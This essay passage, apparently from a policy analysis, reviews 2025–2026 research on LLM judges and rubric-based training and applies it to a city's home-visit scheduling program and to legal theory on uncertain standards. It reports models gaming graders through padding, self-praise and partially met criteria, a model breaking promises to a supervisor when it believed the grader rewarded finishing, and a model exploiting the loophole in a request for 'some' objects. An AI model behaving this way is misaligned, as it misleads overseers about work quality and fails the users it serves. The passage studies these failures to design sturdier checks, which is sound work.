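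A judge can agree well with experts on average and still fail to pick the best of several answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four answers to one prompt, with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is random and the chosen answer's quality averages 0.74. The same judge may agree well with experts overall because it can tell easy prompts from hard ones. So the city should test its judge on competing drafts for the same week rather than on schedules from good and bad weeks.

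### Training on a judge's verdicts

Developers also train language models on the verdicts of LLM judges. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores each against a rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Researchers need a second measure, not used in training, to find out whether the answers are really improving.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions using a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, both the cheap judge and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much graded answers to a separate set of questions. The cheap judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Harsher grading by the stronger judge would explain the gap between the scores, but not why one fell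 while the other rose.

The fault may lie with the judge or with the rubric, and Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. To find the judge's errors, they had three leading models apply the same rubric to the same answers, then measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge all three models rejected. With a weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Typically, the judge had credited an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement, only implied the required point, or made a related but different one.

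A test for faults in the rubric had the three models compare answers with and without it. With the rubric, the models preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% penalised faults. Listing every way an answer could go wrong is much harder than listing what a good one should mention.

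*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares several ways of rewarding a medical model and identifies adding up points as another cause. In the table, coverage is the score on the kind of rubric used in training, and appropriateness is the score on doctors' criteria not used in training. An LLM judge awarded both scores.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
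| Points for each criterion, added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with a lower limit on length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| The same criteria in groups, with points only for a complete group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups that certain faults void | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When a score is the sum of separate points, a model can miss the one decision that matters and make up the lost points with easy advice. Told "My baby has a fever", the model trained this way wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. A home-help program could leave a frail man alone and make up the points by phoning other families about small changes. This is another reason to check hard constraints separately. But none of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level.

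The researchers could predict the problem before training by making small changes to the untrained model's answers and rescoring them with the judge. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing changed it by about one point. The city could run this test in an afternoon by making last month's schedules worse in some obvious way and checking whether the judge's score drops.

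Researchers have tried other remedies with partial success:

- Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. This hardly changed the best score the stronger judge gave, but it softened the later decline, by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad made the decline worse.
- Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality fell as the total score rose. They had answers compete on each aspect separately, which made improvement more stable.
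- *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that gained points by asserting that they were correct. Their scores fell when the judge had to quote the text that met each criterion.
- Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheap signal for when to stop. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without it. This measure peaked within 100 training steps of the three-model panel's score in every run.

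A model trained against a flawed judge does not always learn to exploit the flaw. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made a judge favour a superficial feature, such as self-praise, and trained a small model against that judge. The model exploited the bias in six of eight experiments, starting between steps 68 and 478 of training. It started sooner when the feature was already common in good answers. In the other two experiments it never exploited the bias, perhaps because the feature was too rare for training to reinforce. In the worst case, the model scored 36.1 on a medical test, compared with 47.4 after training with a judge without the added bias and 42.8 before any training.

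### Pleasing the grader and keeping to the letter

In most of these experiments, the model does not need to represent the judge, because training rewards whatever scores well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model acts on beliefs about what its grader rewards. This is hard to detect, because a model that tries to score well and one that tries to do what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour.

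The researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing, and 24% when it supposedly rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

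So the late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. In 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also grew on average during training, though not equally in every test. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers and didn't mention the grader, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little. The versions tested lacked safety training, so the percentages don't measure how often a released model would break a promise. But a program with this tendency could pass every audit as long as the judge and the council agreed. A city that buys a program probably can't train two copies of it, so it would have to ask the developer to run such a test.

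A model can also keep to the wording of a request while defeating its purpose, even without training against a judge. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with users' requests. A user then asked for "some". Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, whether it had ten or 10,000. When asked what the user wanted, it always correctly answered more than one. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models generally gave more than one object.

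These models are old, and the researchers had given them a goal that conflicted with the user's. The city's program also has such a goal, because it is supposed to reduce travel. If a family asks for "some morning visits", a program could schedule only one a month and report that it had complied. Asking the program what the family meant would not reveal the problem, since it might answer correctly and still schedule only one a month.

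### Can an unclear line deter?

A precise rule lets people know exactly how far they can go. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, show that a profit-seeking firm that knows the line will go right up to it and stop, provided the penalty reflects the harm. A firm that doesn't know where a court will draw the line has less reason to take care, because it may get away with a breach. But each bit of extra care also lowers its chance of having to pay, which can make it more careful than the law requires.

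The table of start times shows both results. If the city publishes a cut-off of 9:30 and enforces it every time, the program starts visits at 9:30, whether the penalty for a breach is 60 points or 300. With the unpredictable judge, it also starts them at 9:30 if the penalty is 60. If the penalty is 300, the best start is 9:10, because a 5% risk of a flag at 9:20 lowers the expected score by 15 points, and starting ten minutes later saves only ten points.

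An unclear line therefore deters best when even a slight breach carries a large penalty and a little more care makes that penalty much less likely. If the penalty starts at zero and rises with the extra harm, Calfee and Craswell show that uncertainty can lead to too little care but never to too much. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) adds that uncertainty hurts firms when regulators are more likely to pursue larger breaches.

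Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, give a different argument, about laws the state cannot afford to enforce. If the city publishes a limit of 9:30 and ignores visits at 9:35, the company that runs the program learns that small breaches are safe. If the city only demands "reasonable" punctuality and does nothing about 9:35, the company can't tell whether the city is short of inspectors or considers 9:35 reasonable. This doubt may keep the company complying, even though a standard usually costs more to enforce than a rule. The argument presumably works only for borderline cases, because nobody would think the city had inspected a noon visit and found it reasonable.

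A standard can also help the authority learn how much compliance costs. Kaplow compared the costs of working out what the law should require, but Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, consider costs that only the regulated firms know. If ten small companies planned home visits, the city could watch their first schedules to see how hard punctuality is and set a suitable requirement. No single company could influence that requirement much. This works best when the city is very unsure of the costs and the companies can cheaply correct a schedule that turns out to be too lax.

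Waiting to see the first schedule before setting a rule can fail when the city deals with one large company. Suppose a family gains ten points from a punctual visit and the company loses six by providing it. The company loses five more if it has to replan a late visit to make it punctual. It can therefore plan late visits at first, because making them punctual would then lose it 11 points, more than the family would gain, and the city would no longer find punctuality worth demanding. If the city had announced the rule in advance, the company would have provided punctual visits and lost only six points on each. A city that uses one program for all its visits is in the same position.

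### When the program can ask first

In the legal argument, finding the limit is slow and expensive. A firm may learn of a few court rulings in a decade, and it risks a penalty if it tests the limit itself. Even so, according to *Probabilistic Compliance*, the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time, and a regulator can respond either by clarifying the law or by repeating that it is still unclear.

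A program in training gets far more feedback than any firm. In the experiments with the medical model, each training run had 300 steps, with eight answers to each of 64 prompts at every step, for a total of 153,600 verdicts. Bad answers harmed no patients and led to no fines. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the loss in appropriateness came within the first 50 steps. Even if the rubric is vague, training can fit the program to the way one judge applies it. The program can then exploit the judge's habits as if they were a rule, which families have never seen.

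Deterrence also works only on someone who expects a penalty. A company can become more careful because it fears a ruling that no court has yet made, but an ordinary scheduling program changes only if the penalty is part of what it optimises. The legal argument therefore applies to the company that builds and tunes the program, as long as the company cannot consult the city's judge freely.

Keeping the judge secret gives limited protection, because the company can optimise its program against another model. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but that the kinds of mistake were almost the same. A schedule that exploits one judge's errors may therefore get past another. Human supervisors who review a random sample are harder to optimise against, provided the company does not train the program on their verdicts.

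The city can make a check unpredictable without keeping the meaning of its words secret. It can publish the cut-off for "around nine", so that families know what to expect, and withhold only which visits the supervisors will examine. For "fair", it can publish its rulings on past cases and have supervisors choose new households and comparisons each month. The company would then know what the council wants without having a fixed test to train against.
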